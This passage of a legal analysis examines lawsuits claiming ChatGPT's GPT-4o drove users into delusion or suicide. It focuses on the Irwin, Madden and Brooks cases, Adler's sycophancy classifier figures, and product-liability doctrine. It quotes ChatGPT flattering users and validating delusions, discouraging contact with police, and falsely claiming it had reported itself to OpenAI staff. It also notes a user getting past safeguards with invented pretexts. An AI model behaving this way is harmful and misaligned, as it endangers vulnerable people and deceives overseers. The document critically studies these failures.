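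On 18 June a psychiatrist diagnosed Irwin with "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". This is probably the best evidence in the three cases, because a doctor connected the illness to chatbots months before anybody sued. But psychiatrists use that diagnosis for episodes lasting less than a month, and Irwin was back in hospital ten days later and again in July, so a later doctor may have changed the diagnosis.

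Irwin's lawyers write that he had no history of psychiatric incidents. However, ChatGPT saved a note about him in its persistent memory that mentions "deep depression" after the breakup. The note is a chatbot's summary, not a medical record, but OpenAI will surely quote it. Irwin can too, because it shows that ChatGPT had stored a description of his low mood alongside praise for ChronoDrive.

It is hard to tell what ended the episode, or whether ChatGPT was involved in the relapses. According to the lawyers, Irwin had been away from ChatGPT for about two months when he returned on 26 July and it greeted him as "you glorious maniac". They attribute the gap to inpatient care, but by their own dates he was out of hospital for most of it and was readmitted on 25 July. If he did not use ChatGPT during those two months, he relapsed twice without it. OpenAI can argue that his illness did not depend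 on ChatGPT, though his lawyers can answer that a psychosis may continue after its trigger has gone.

Irwin lost his job and his home, and his lawyers expect him to need further therapy and probably a new career. In July his mother asked OpenAI to help pay for his care. By the lawyers' account, the company negotiated for six weeks and was mainly interested in studying him to improve its models. His mother also asked ChatGPT to assess its own conduct, and it listed six failures, including escalating the story instead of pausing. The lawyers call these admissions, but the list is weak evidence because a chatbot asked what it did wrong will usually produce one, especially if it is sycophantic.

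Tech Justice Law says that Irwin wants both money and an injunction.

### Hannah Madden

Madden, from North Carolina, worked for the technology company StackAdapt and first used ChatGPT for writing and translation. By June 2025, according to press coverage of her complaint, she had begun asking it about spirituality outside working hours. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, ChatGPT started to answer as if it were a divine being and told her she was "a starseed, a light being, a cosmic traveler".

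She was already interested in New Age practices, according to Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Many people believe in starseeds, souls that supposedly come from other worlds, without being ill, so the quoted line does not by itself show a delusion. But her lawyers also allege that ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human. They say it told her that her parents had "played roles in a story too small for your soul".

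According to her lawyers, ChatGPT encouraged her to quit her job, overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards, saying divine forces would wipe out the debt. She never asks outright in the published excerpts whether any of this is true, but she does voice doubts. When she regretted resigning, ChatGPT replied that staying would have "kept dimming your light". When she worried about money, it replied, "You're not building debt. You're building alignment." Ordinary budgeting advice would have helped her more at that point than any discussion of her beliefs.

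Her family and friends eventually asked the police to check on her. ChatGPT told her that she did not have to let the officers in and offered to help her "visualize a protective field". It was roughly right about the law, since American police without a warrant can usually enter a home only with consent or in an emergency. But this was terrible advice for someone whose family feared for her safety, and it discouraged contact with the people most likely to see that she was ill.

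She later went into psychiatric care against her will. Her lawyers don't say when, for how long, or whether the stay ended her beliefs. She sued on 6 November, so if the spiritual chats began in June, the whole episode lasted at most about five months. Tech Justice Law describes the manipulation as going on throughout 2025, which would make it longer.

She alleges that she lost a job, her credit, her home and her relationship with her family. Pay slips, bank statements and court records should make the financial losses fairly easy to check. The announcement describes her as facing bankruptcy and eviction, but in the message it quotes, she told ChatGPT that both were already on her record. ChatGPT kept offering advice about "the ascension".

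Neither summary says whether Madden had any earlier mental illness. Tech Justice Law says only that she was self-sufficient before the episode. The omission may mean nothing, but the same lawyers state that Irwin and Brooks had no such history. They also listed suicidal thoughts, which neither summary describes, among Madden's injuries in the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order.

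### Allan Brooks

Brooks, the founder of a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes, and occasionally to complain about life. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms. It explained pi correctly and offered him a diagram.

The flattery in the quoted chats began when he remarked that existing mathematics looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He and ChatGPT developed a theory in which numbers emerge over time rather than being fixed, and ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics". According to the amended complaint from the Social Media Victims Law Center, within a week ChatGPT was recommending a paid subscription so that they could work "almost like lab partners", and he bought one.

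ChatGPT then told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages, and reported simulations that seemed to confirm this. It helped him write warnings to organisations including the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. He added "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile at ChatGPT's suggestion. When nobody answered the warnings, ChatGPT told him at least one security agency was probably watching him.

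On 19 May Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic. ChatGPT replied that he was neither manic nor delusional. A few lines earlier in the same reply, while explaining how things must look to his brother, it had mentioned that Brooks was "barely sleeping", which is a well-known warning sign of mania.

Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* alleges that Brooks used ChatGPT for more than 300 hours in 21 days, or over 14 hours a day. The complaint gives the period as four weeks in one place, but three is more likely because ChatGPT was already writing to him about the aftermath by 24 May.

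The episode ended when Brooks described his discoveries to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which said the chance that they were true was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He went back to ChatGPT, which defended the theory for a while and then conceded that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight".

He also wanted OpenAI to know what had happened. ChatGPT assured him that it had flagged the conversation and that staff would review it as a serious incident, but it had no way to do this. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the assurances so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

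Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself. One reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, according to the part of Adler's account reprinted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025). A support agent later acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

His lawyers write that he had no signs or diagnosis of mental illness before May 2025. Journalists have repeated this, but no medical records are public. Unlike Irwin and Madden, he does not claim that he was hospitalized. He claims losses to his business, finances, reputation and relationships, but the complaint gives no figure for any of them. He told the *New York Times* that he was left fearing he had an undiagnosed disorder.

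Brooks wants OpenAI "held accountable" and says AI companies only pretend to regulate themselves, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design drove him to mental*. OpenAI's spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said the company trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. In its earlier reply to Nolan, the company pointed out that Brooks had used an older version of ChatGPT and said it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

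### The analyses of his transcript

Adler read the transcript, more than a million words, with Brooks's permission and published his analysis in October 2025. He based his account of the false reports to OpenAI on reading the messages. To assess the flattery, he also used classifiers, programs that detect whether a message shows a particular trait. OpenAI had developed these with MIT researchers and released them publicly earlier that year, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

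Brooks's lawyers reprint Adler's chart of one conversation, titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel". The chart covers more than 200 messages from ChatGPT but does not give the exact number. The counts in the last column assume a total of 220, which fits all four percentages.

| Trait | Share of messages flagged | Count if the total was 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | 90.9% | 200 |
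| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% | 189 |
| Over-validation | 83.2% | 183 |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% | 180 |

Landymore applies two of the figures to ChatGPT's messages to Brooks in general, but Adler limits them to this conversation in the caption and warns that the rate varies between conversations. The four figures also overlap, because the classifiers are largely detecting the same gushing tone. If 200 of 220 messages affirmed Brooks's uniqueness and 189 agreed without reservation, at least 169 did both.

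The 83 per cent figure also has no baseline. To know whether it is unusual, one would need to run the same classifiers on ordinary conversations, including happy ones about weddings or a new job, where a human reader might not object to constant positivity. It would also help to have people label a sample of Brooks's messages without seeing the classifiers' answers, to find out how often they were wrong. A classifier for tone can flag a reply as too agreeable, but it can't check the mathematics to tell whether the agreement was deserved, or measure how the reply affected Brooks.

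Adler's strongest point still holds. He told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His argument only requires classifiers accurate enough to pick out a conversation for a person to read, and almost anyone who read this one would have been worried.

The lawyers say that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time. This figure is widely repeated but less well supported. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues also mention more than fifty reassurances in their summary of the case, but they were working from press reports, so this is probably the same count. It is unclear what counted as a check, though several of his questions were very plain.

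### "Do I sound crazy?"

Brooks asked ChatGPT for its honest thoughts on his ideas and added, "Do I sound crazy, or someone who is delusional?" ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." It said he was asking questions that "stretch the edges of human understanding", and that this made people uncomfortable because most had learned to accept the structure of things without questioning it. The lawyers' announcement puts a shorter version of the reply in quotation marks, which is another reason to prefer the complaints where they exist.

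Brooks had asked about his ideas and about himself. ChatGPT praised him for asking questions but didn't address whether his answers were right. The remark about other people's discomfort was probably the most harmful part, because it gave him a reason to discount anyone who disagreed. When his brother disagreed, ChatGPT again attributed the disagreement to something his brother had failed to see.

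To correct Brooks, ChatGPT would have had to start with the mathematics. It could have told him, without insulting him, that someone without training was extremely unlikely to have solved several famous problems in a few days of chatting. It would also have had to take back its earlier praise. Brooks had been treating that praise as an expert's opinion, so if ChatGPT had only added a cautious sentence, he would still have had a great deal of apparent evidence that he was right.

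Brooks needed a test that did not depend on ChatGPT, which ruled out more simulations reported in the chat. By 13 May, ChatGPT was telling him that he had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys. A friend with some technical knowledge could have made a new key of that size, kept the secret part and asked Brooks to recover it. If his code had failed, ChatGPT could not have explained the failure away for long.

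Brooks's question about himself was harder to answer. A chatbot can't diagnose anyone, and a flat "yes" would have been reckless. But it could have told him that it couldn't judge, asked about his sleep and meals, and suggested that he stop for the night and talk to his family or a doctor. It would then have had to avoid offering to continue the project. It would also have had to repeat its answer the next day, because Brooks kept asking, and one sound reply among fifty bad ones might not have helped him much.

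Even a hobbyist benefits from learning that a proof is probably wrong, so the first part of the corrective reply would do no harm to amateurs with bold theories. Most of them are having fun, though, and OpenAI could fairly object that ChatGPT can't treat them all as patients. The questions about health are appropriate only when someone asks if he is delusional or reports that he has stopped sleeping.

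Gemini's estimate of the probability was apparently enough to end Brooks's delusion. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect, because Gemini was responding to a fresh summary, whereas ChatGPT's replies came after weeks of mutual encouragement, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. Adler recommends nudging users to end long sessions and start new ones, and Brooks's experience gives that some support.

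### How these cases differ in law from the deaths

The three survivors bring claims for strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practices. None of them alleges negligence per se, whether based on the law against aiding a suicide or on any other law. A ruling that the assisted suicide law does not cover a chatbot would therefore not affect their claims.

The survivors can also testify. On failure to warn, a jury will want to know whether a warning would have changed anything. Brooks can say under oath whether he would have stopped, while the families of the dead can only infer what their relatives would have done. OpenAI can cross-examine the survivors and, because they are suing over their own mental health, seek their psychiatric records and ask for an examination by its own expert. Irwin may remember little of late May 2025, and all three now know the outcome, which can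 colour their memory of what they believed at the time.

The logs should make up for some of this. Brooks's log was complete enough for Adler to study the whole episode, and Irwin's mother obtained his transcripts. It is not public how much of Madden's log survives. Irwin's lawyers assert that ChatGPT never challenged his physics or suggested professional help, and OpenAI can search his chats for a counterexample. Neither side can do this as easily for Amaurie Lacey, because he deleted most of his chats.

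Damages may be the survivors' biggest legal difficulty. In negligence and strict product liability cases, California courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses unless the defendant also injured someone or damaged other property. When there is no physical injury, they usually allow claims for emotional distress only if the distress is serious. Irwin is in the best position because he has a diagnosis and spent weeks in hospital. Madden's involuntary commitment should help her in the same way. Her lost wages and debts would count as results of an injury if the court accepts that ChatGPT made her ill, but much of her claim could fail if the court finds that she only took bad financial advice. Brooks has an extraordinary transcript but, as far as the complaint shows, no diagnosis, so he may have to prove that his injury was serious mostly through his own testimony and that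 of people who saw him.

A private plaintiff claiming unfair business practices must have lost money or property. On this claim, the court can order the company to return money but cannot award ordinary damages. Irwin and Brooks both paid for ChatGPT, so they can cite at least their subscription fees as a loss. Brooks subscribed on ChatGPT's recommendation.

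## The plaintiffs' case: a dangerous design released without adequate testing

The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep people talking. They use this to explain the harm to users with very different concerns: Allan Brooks wanted to understand pi, Hannah Madden asked about spirituality, and Joshua Enneking was already thinking about suicide. They say a chatbot that holds attention by agreeing, remembering and showing affection is pleasant for most users, but the same behavior is dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality or planning to die. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, described ChatGPT as "designed to blur the line between tool and companion".

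The plaintiffs' lawyers have a legal reason to blame ChatGPT's design rather than individual replies. ChatGPT produces an enormous number of replies, so a jury could see a few terrible ones as bad luck. But a feature that OpenAI chose and left on is part of the design, and under California law a company can be liable for a defective design even if it meant well.

The plaintiffs have weaker evidence about OpenAI's motive. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025), the lawyers infer that the company wanted long sessions from the fact that ChatGPT's replies kept inviting Brooks to go on. They quote no internal document that made session length a goal, but they do quote OpenAI's public account of its April 2025 update, for which the company rewarded the model when users gave a reply a thumbs-up. That is evidence of training for approval, which is close to training for engagement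 but not the same. The difference matters little for strict liability, which doesn't depend on motive, but it could matter a great deal for punitive damages.

### The features they attack

In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order, the lawyers listed five features: persistent memory, a human-like manner, sycophancy, prompts to continue and constant availability.

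OpenAI turned persistent memory on by default. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT collected Brooks's principles, beliefs and tastes and used them to write replies that would appeal to him. Memory also lets a false belief carry over from one chat to the next. A chatbot that has stored a user's earlier enthusiasm for a strange theory treats the theory as sound from the start of the next chat, while a friend hearing it for the first time might question it.

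The lawyers wrongly define memory as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which has nothing to do with what ChatGPT stored about Brooks. A chatbot also doesn't need persistent memory to build on its own earlier replies within one conversation, such as the long one that Steven Adler analysed. To blame the memory feature, the lawyers will have to show which replies drew on other chats.

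The lawyers argue that ChatGPT's human-like phrases, such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you", lead users to treat it as a friend or therapist, confide in it and trust its advice, although it does not care about them. Users may then come to prefer it to people, who get tired and disagree. Zane Shamblin's case fits this argument less well because he knew he was talking to a machine, but his parents' lawyers can answer that people grow attached to things they know are not human.

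Sycophancy matters most in the delusion cases, where the lawyers say it creates an "echo chamber of one". They trace it to training, in which a language model produces replies, receives scores for them and shifts towards the kind that score well. The April 2025 update added users' ratings to the scoring. OpenAI later acknowledged that this had weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check. People like agreement, so the model learned to agree more. The lawyers also cite experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and were keener to use the model again. They credit this research to OpenAI, but it appears to be by Myra Cheng and colleagues, mostly Stanford academics.

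The prompts to continue are the questions and offers at the end of ChatGPT's replies. The first one quoted in Brooks's complaint, the offer of a diagram of pi, was harmless, but the lawyers object that ChatGPT kept making such offers when he needed to stop. Constant availability removes another natural break, since a friend eventually goes to bed. Crisis lines are open all night too, though, so availability alone is a weak objection. The stronger objection is that ChatGPT never ended a conversation, even at the height of Jacob Irwin's crisis.

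The lawyers also offer a biological explanation, suggesting that ChatGPT worsens "aberrant salience". Psychiatrists use this term for a state in which unimportant things seem full of meaning, and many of them connect it with the brain chemical dopamine. The lawyers' suggestion is plausible for Brooks, since ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him. But the study they cite to link chatbot use to disturbed dopamine signalling dates from 2012, ten years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

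### Why they blame the testing

The lawyers allege that OpenAI left too little time for careful testing, which should have revealed any danger in these features. By their account, Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google planned to present its new Gemini model on 14 May, so he moved GPT-4o's release forward to 13 May. They say this left one week for safety tests that should have taken months.

More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it for the right tests. From OpenAI's August 2025 technical report on a later model, GPT-5, the lawyers infer that the company had tested GPT-4o's handling of harmful requests with single questions. On those tests, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent in the category covering self-harm instructions. But Brooks and Shamblin had very long conversations, and OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in such conversations.

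This is the plaintiffs' best link between the hurried launch and the injuries, but the injuries came about a year later. By then OpenAI had had plenty of time to test long conversations. The lawyers could fairly reply that the delay makes the company's failure worse, but their complaint would then be more about the year of inaction than the hurried launch.

### The two tests for a defective design

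*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the legal claims as familiar doctrines that plaintiffs are applying to a novel situation. The main claim is strict liability for a design defect, which applies only to products. Whether ChatGPT is a product is disputed, so the plaintiffs' lawyers hedge by calling it a product "and/or product-like software".

The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A plaintiff who satisfies either one can win.

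Under the consumer expectations test, the plaintiff must prove that the product, when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff must also prove that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one.

Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff has to prove only that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is a big advantage for the plaintiffs, because OpenAI loses if the jury finds the risks and benefits evenly balanced. In weighing them, the jury considers how serious and how likely the potential harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had.

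In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the first test to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Jurors know that a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light, but they need an engineer's help to judge how a wheel should behave in a particular crash.

### Applying the tests to Brooks

Brooks's complaint quotes enough of his chats for a reader to apply both tests, but his lawyers' own attempt is little help. They seem to have copied the section on legal claims from Madden's complaint. In it they blame GPT-4o for the loss of "her job and apartment", and they later ask for judgment for "Allan Madden". They also mention advice to avoid the police, which comes from Madden's story, not Brooks's. The reader has to rebuild the argument from the facts earlier in the document.

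Brooks used ChatGPT to ask about mathematics, which OpenAI certainly intended people to do. By 2025 an ordinary user probably expected a chatbot to get some things wrong, so a false statement about numbers would not satisfy the consumer expectations test. But few users would expect it to assure them that its errors were correct. When Brooks asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, ChatGPT said that it was not and that his code would work in the real world. Later it claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI's staff. An ordinary user might not expect a chatbot to be able to do this, but would hardly expect it to falsely claim that it had.

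OpenAI can cite *Soule* in response. Jurors can read the transcript and decide whether it would have surprised them, but they will find it harder to know from everyday experience how a chatbot should recognise the first signs of mania in a man who first asked about pi. If the judge thinks that question needs expert testimony, Brooks will have to rely on the risk-benefit test.

He would then have to prove that the design contributed to his harm. If he proved this, OpenAI would have to justify the design. He should be specific about which part of the design harmed him, and sycophancy is the obvious choice, given how many of ChatGPT's replies OpenAI's own classifiers flagged.

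The lawyers list psychosis and suicide to show how serious the risk was. Brooks was never in hospital, but the jury weighs the harm the design could do as well as the harm it did to him. As evidence of the risk's likelihood, the lawyers cite figures that OpenAI released in October 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. About 0.07 per cent of them, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of conditions such as mania or psychosis in a given week, and 0.15 per cent, or 1.2 million, had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning. Many of these people would have been in trouble without ChatGPT, and OpenAI published the figures five months after Brooks's crisis, so they are at best an indirect guide to GPT-4o's behaviour that May.

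The lawyers propose a safer design in which ChatGPT would end such conversations. They point out that it already refuses to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. A request for lyrics is much easier to recognise than a delusion, so the comparison proves less than they suggest.

OpenAI could more easily defend ChatGPT's memory and friendly manner, which many people find useful. It would struggle to defend sycophancy, because it is hard to see what any user gains from false praise. Yet the lawyers don't list sycophancy by name among the design defects in this claim. They list "engagement-maximizing features", the lack of automatic endings to conversations, and conflicting programming directives, which they don't identify.

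### Failure to warn and negligence

To prove strict liability for failure to warn, a plaintiff must show that the product had a risk the company knew about, or could have known about from the science of the time. The plaintiff must also show that ordinary users were unlikely to recognise the risk, and that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in the harm. The lawyers allege that OpenAI knew of the risk from its safety staff, its moderation systems, outside research and records of harm to users. They argue that users could not have known, because OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a helpful tool with safeguards and its crisis-line messages made it look safer than it was. They say OpenAI should have warned people about psychological dependency, the limits of its safety features and the special danger to vulnerable users.

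The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that OpenAI knew all this when it released GPT-4o, but nobody could have recorded harm to GPT-4o's users before its release. They would do better to argue that OpenAI kept supplying ChatGPT and could have added a warning at any time before the injury. The warning would also have had to reach the right person. Amaurie Lacey's family thought ChatGPT was helping him, so a notice to parents might have done more good than another message to him.

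The two negligence claims rest on nearly the same facts, but here the jury would judge OpenAI's conduct. The plaintiffs must prove that the company owed users reasonable care, that it failed to provide it, and that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm. For negligent design, the lawyers allege that a careful company would have tested GPT-4o thoroughly, given it consistent safety rules and built in hard stops for conversations about delusions and other crises. According to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a summary of the Shamblin complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods, Shamblin's parents also allege that OpenAI was careless because it gathered extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept encouraging them. For negligent failure to warn, the plaintiffs must prove that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger and that a reasonable company would have warned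 users.

The negligence claims are harder to win than strict liability claims under the risk-benefit test, because the burden of proof never shifts to OpenAI. But they could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, because service providers must also take reasonable care. They also make the hurried testing directly relevant. In a trial on strict liability alone, OpenAI could argue that the jury should judge the finished product and ignore how the company made it.

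### Unfair competition, wrongful death and survival

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the lawyers allege all three. They rely partly on section 2903 of the Business and Professions Code, which bans practising psychology without a licence. They argue that ChatGPT did this by using open-ended questions and "clinical empathy" to change how users felt and behaved. McGuireWoods calls this an unconventional claim. The claim fits Shamblin and Enneking, who wrote to ChatGPT about their despair, better than Brooks, who wrote mostly about mathematics.

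Brooks's complaint adds that any human would face criminal prosecution for the same conduct. That can't be right, since a friend who praises a bad theory commits no crime. Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025) softens the claim to "liability or prosecution". The lawyers also allege fraud, on the grounds that OpenAI promoted safety features it knew often failed. California courts require the plaintiff to have relied on the false statement, but Brooks's lawyers mention no advertisement that he saw.

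The families' additional claims depend on the others. To win a wrongful death claim, a relative with the right to sue must prove that a wrongful act, such as supplying a defective product, caused the death. The relative can recover damages for lost support and companionship but not for grief.

California long excluded compensation for the dead person's own pain and suffering from survival actions, but a temporary exception that began in 2022 covers suits filed in November 2025. Survival actions also allow punitive damages, which are generally unavailable for wrongful death. Joe Ceccanti's survival action may include the largest pre-death losses, because he lost a job and was hospitalized against his will.

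The "five shared claims" in the table are strict liability for design defect, strict liability for failure to warn, negligent design, negligent failure to warn, and unfair competition. The last two columns show which criminal laws the families cite for negligence per se.

| Suit | Five shared claims | Wrongful death and survival | Law against aiding suicide | Manslaughter law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
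| Shamblin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lacey | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enneking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fox (for Ceccanti) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Madden | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brooks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Irwin | Yes | No | No | No |

Irwin's complaint contains no wrongful death claim, so his lawyers listed one in the petition by mistake. The table is based on the assumption that the same is true of Madden's complaint.

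### Why Altman is a defendant

Running a company does not by itself make an executive liable for its wrongs in California. In the leading case, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a housing association's directors made a resident disconnect the lights outside her home, and an intruder attacked her there that night. The California Supreme Court held that directors can be personally liable if they ordered or took part in the careless act, or if they knew or should have known of a danger under their control and carelessly failed to deal with it. The plaintiff must also show that a sensible person knowing the same facts would have acted differently.

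The lawyers allege that Altman brought the launch forward and personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In Brooks's complaint, they cite unnamed "reports" for the shortened testing and give no source for the claim that Altman overruled anyone.

The allegation also concerns May 2024, but Brooks's crisis came after OpenAI expanded persistent memory in April 2025, and his lawyers do not allege that Altman himself decided on that expansion. Strict liability is also difficult to apply to Altman, because courts usually impose it on businesses that make or sell a product. To address this, the lawyers allege that he personally took part in designing, distributing and selling GPT-4o.

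Altman's alleged conduct may help the plaintiffs even if the court dismisses the claims against him. To win punitive damages, they need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company generally has to pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or approved the misconduct. If Altman knew of a serious danger to users and cut the testing anyway, the plaintiffs could use that against OpenAI as well.

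### The money and changes they ask for

Brooks and Irwin seek compensation for economic losses and for pain and suffering, along with punitive damages, their subscription fees, interest and legal costs. Neither names a sum. Their lawyers say OpenAI's terms of use would send disputes to private arbitration and cap the company's liability at $100 or what the user had paid, whichever is greater. They argue that these terms are unconscionable, partly because a new user sees a large black "Continue" button and only a faint line of text about the terms. But the lawyers describe the sign-up screen as of October 2025, and both men started using ChatGPT in 2023, so they will need evidence of what the screen looked like then.

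Both men also want a court order requiring OpenAI to:

- change ChatGPT's design to reduce psychological dependency
- alert emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs
- prevent false and misleading advice
- display prominent warnings about dependency
- stop marketing ChatGPT as a productivity tool without safety disclosures
- accept quarterly audits by an independent monitor
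- disclose its internal safety testing every year

A court could fairly easily order warnings and audits and check that OpenAI complied, but a ban on false advice would be harder to enforce because every language model makes mistakes. An alert about suicidal thoughts might have helped Shamblin, whose parents were trying to reach him. But to send alerts about delusions, OpenAI would have to decide which beliefs are delusional and then tell the user's relatives. Madden's conversations about starseeds show how difficult that could be.

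Under the unfair competition claim, the two men also ask OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations it obtained "without appropriate safeguards". This could be the most expensive demand. If OpenAI trained later models on such conversations, a deletion order might reach well beyond GPT-4o, and a judge could easily find that disproportionate.

### How the 2026 complaints changed the theory

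In the November suits, the lawyers stressed that Irwin and Brooks had no psychiatric history. By June 2026 the same lawyers had changed their argument, most clearly in Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026). Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, survived a suicide attempt in spring 2025, apparently on 28 March. He had a brain injury and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and he had told ChatGPT about the diagnosis in autumn 2024.

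The lawyers use this history to argue that OpenAI had every reason to foresee the danger when Lines began to believe he was Jesus, because, they allege, its systems had built "a psychiatric profile" of him. When he worried that he was in "a crazy delusion", ChatGPT replied that doubt was "part of the journey". But his history also makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, because he had already had a manic episode on a flight less than three weeks before that exchange.

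Lines's crisis came before the changes of April 2025, so his lawyers point to smaller updates in November 2024 and January 2025, the second of which made ChatGPT use more emojis. If they can show that GPT-4o was already dangerous by March, that could help Brooks explain his crisis in May, because withdrawing one bad update would not have removed the danger.

Lines also brings two new claims, one of which is negligence based on the state's business code. That claim probably relies on the psychology licensing rule, which the lawyers had earlier used to claim unfair competition. In negligence, the rule could lead to ordinary damages and not just a refund. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, plaintiffs in another case make a similar argument about the unlicensed practice of medicine.

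The other new claim is negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on protecting another person must do it carefully, and can be liable if carelessness increases the danger or if people rely on the protection. The claim could suit the Shamblins even better than Lines, because ChatGPT told their son that a trained human was taking over. It also does not require ChatGPT to be a product.

The lawyers have also criticized Altman more sharply. In Lines's complaint, they quote former colleagues who accused him of lying and "creating chaos". These remarks concern his honesty more than GPT-4o's design, and a judge may keep them from the jury. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, which Tech Justice Law filed in July 2026, the plaintiff also sues ten employees and ten investors whom he has yet to identify, a return to the approach the Raine family took in August 2025.

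The lawyers have been less consistent about the criminal laws. Kristie Carrier sued in June over the suicide of her daughter Alice. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) lists claims including wrongful death and survival, but none based on aiding suicide. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* focuses on ChatGPT's failure to end the conversations, flag the account for a person to review or refuse to discuss suicide. When Tech Justice Law announced the Habib case and two others four months later, the claims again included aiding suicide and manslaughter, along with a new one for invasion of privacy.

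Mathias Habib's family also goes further than the earlier plaintiffs. His father, Charbel, questions why OpenAI lets ChatGPT talk to children at all. The family's lawyers say that Mathias, who was 15, had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him, "unprompted", into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Better crisis messages might not have helped if he never sounded like someone in a crisis.

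## OpenAI's case: a service with safeguards, used against its terms

OpenAI has said little in public about any of the seven people. When the suits were filed in November 2025, the company called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted on 25 November, it said it was still reviewing new filings and promised to argue its cases respectfully and handle private information with care. In February 2026, soon after Judge Murphy joined the cases, the company asked the public to reserve judgment, arguing in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

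In the coordinated proceeding, OpenAI supported the petition, sought a stay and described ChatGPT as a service. If a judge accepted that description, product liability law might not apply to ChatGPT, as The San Francisco Focal explains. Press and legal reports describe no answer or demurrer from OpenAI in any of the seven cases, so the best guide to its defence is what it filed in the Raine case.

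### The Raine case and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, who lived in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. He died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling his family and offered to help with a suicide note. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that Raine had mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages as related to self-harm. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* opens with the same five claims that all seven November plaintiffs make, so OpenAI's reply to it is a reasonable preview of the defence those plaintiffs will face.

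OpenAI and Altman filed their answer on 25 November 2025. OpenAI denied the allegations generally, which leaves the Raines to prove each one, and added defences. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, an automated summary, lists lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content.

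OpenAI says Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT. It says that over about nine months, ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told ChatGPT he had asked people around him for help and they had ignored him. According to OpenAI, he got past the safeguards by inventing reasons for his questions, and he also found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. A jury that accepts this account would conclude that OpenAI had built real protections and that Raine deliberately got round them.

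Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act. He also said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

OpenAI may well raise the same defences against the seven November plaintiffs, but they fit some of the seven much better than others.

### The terms of use

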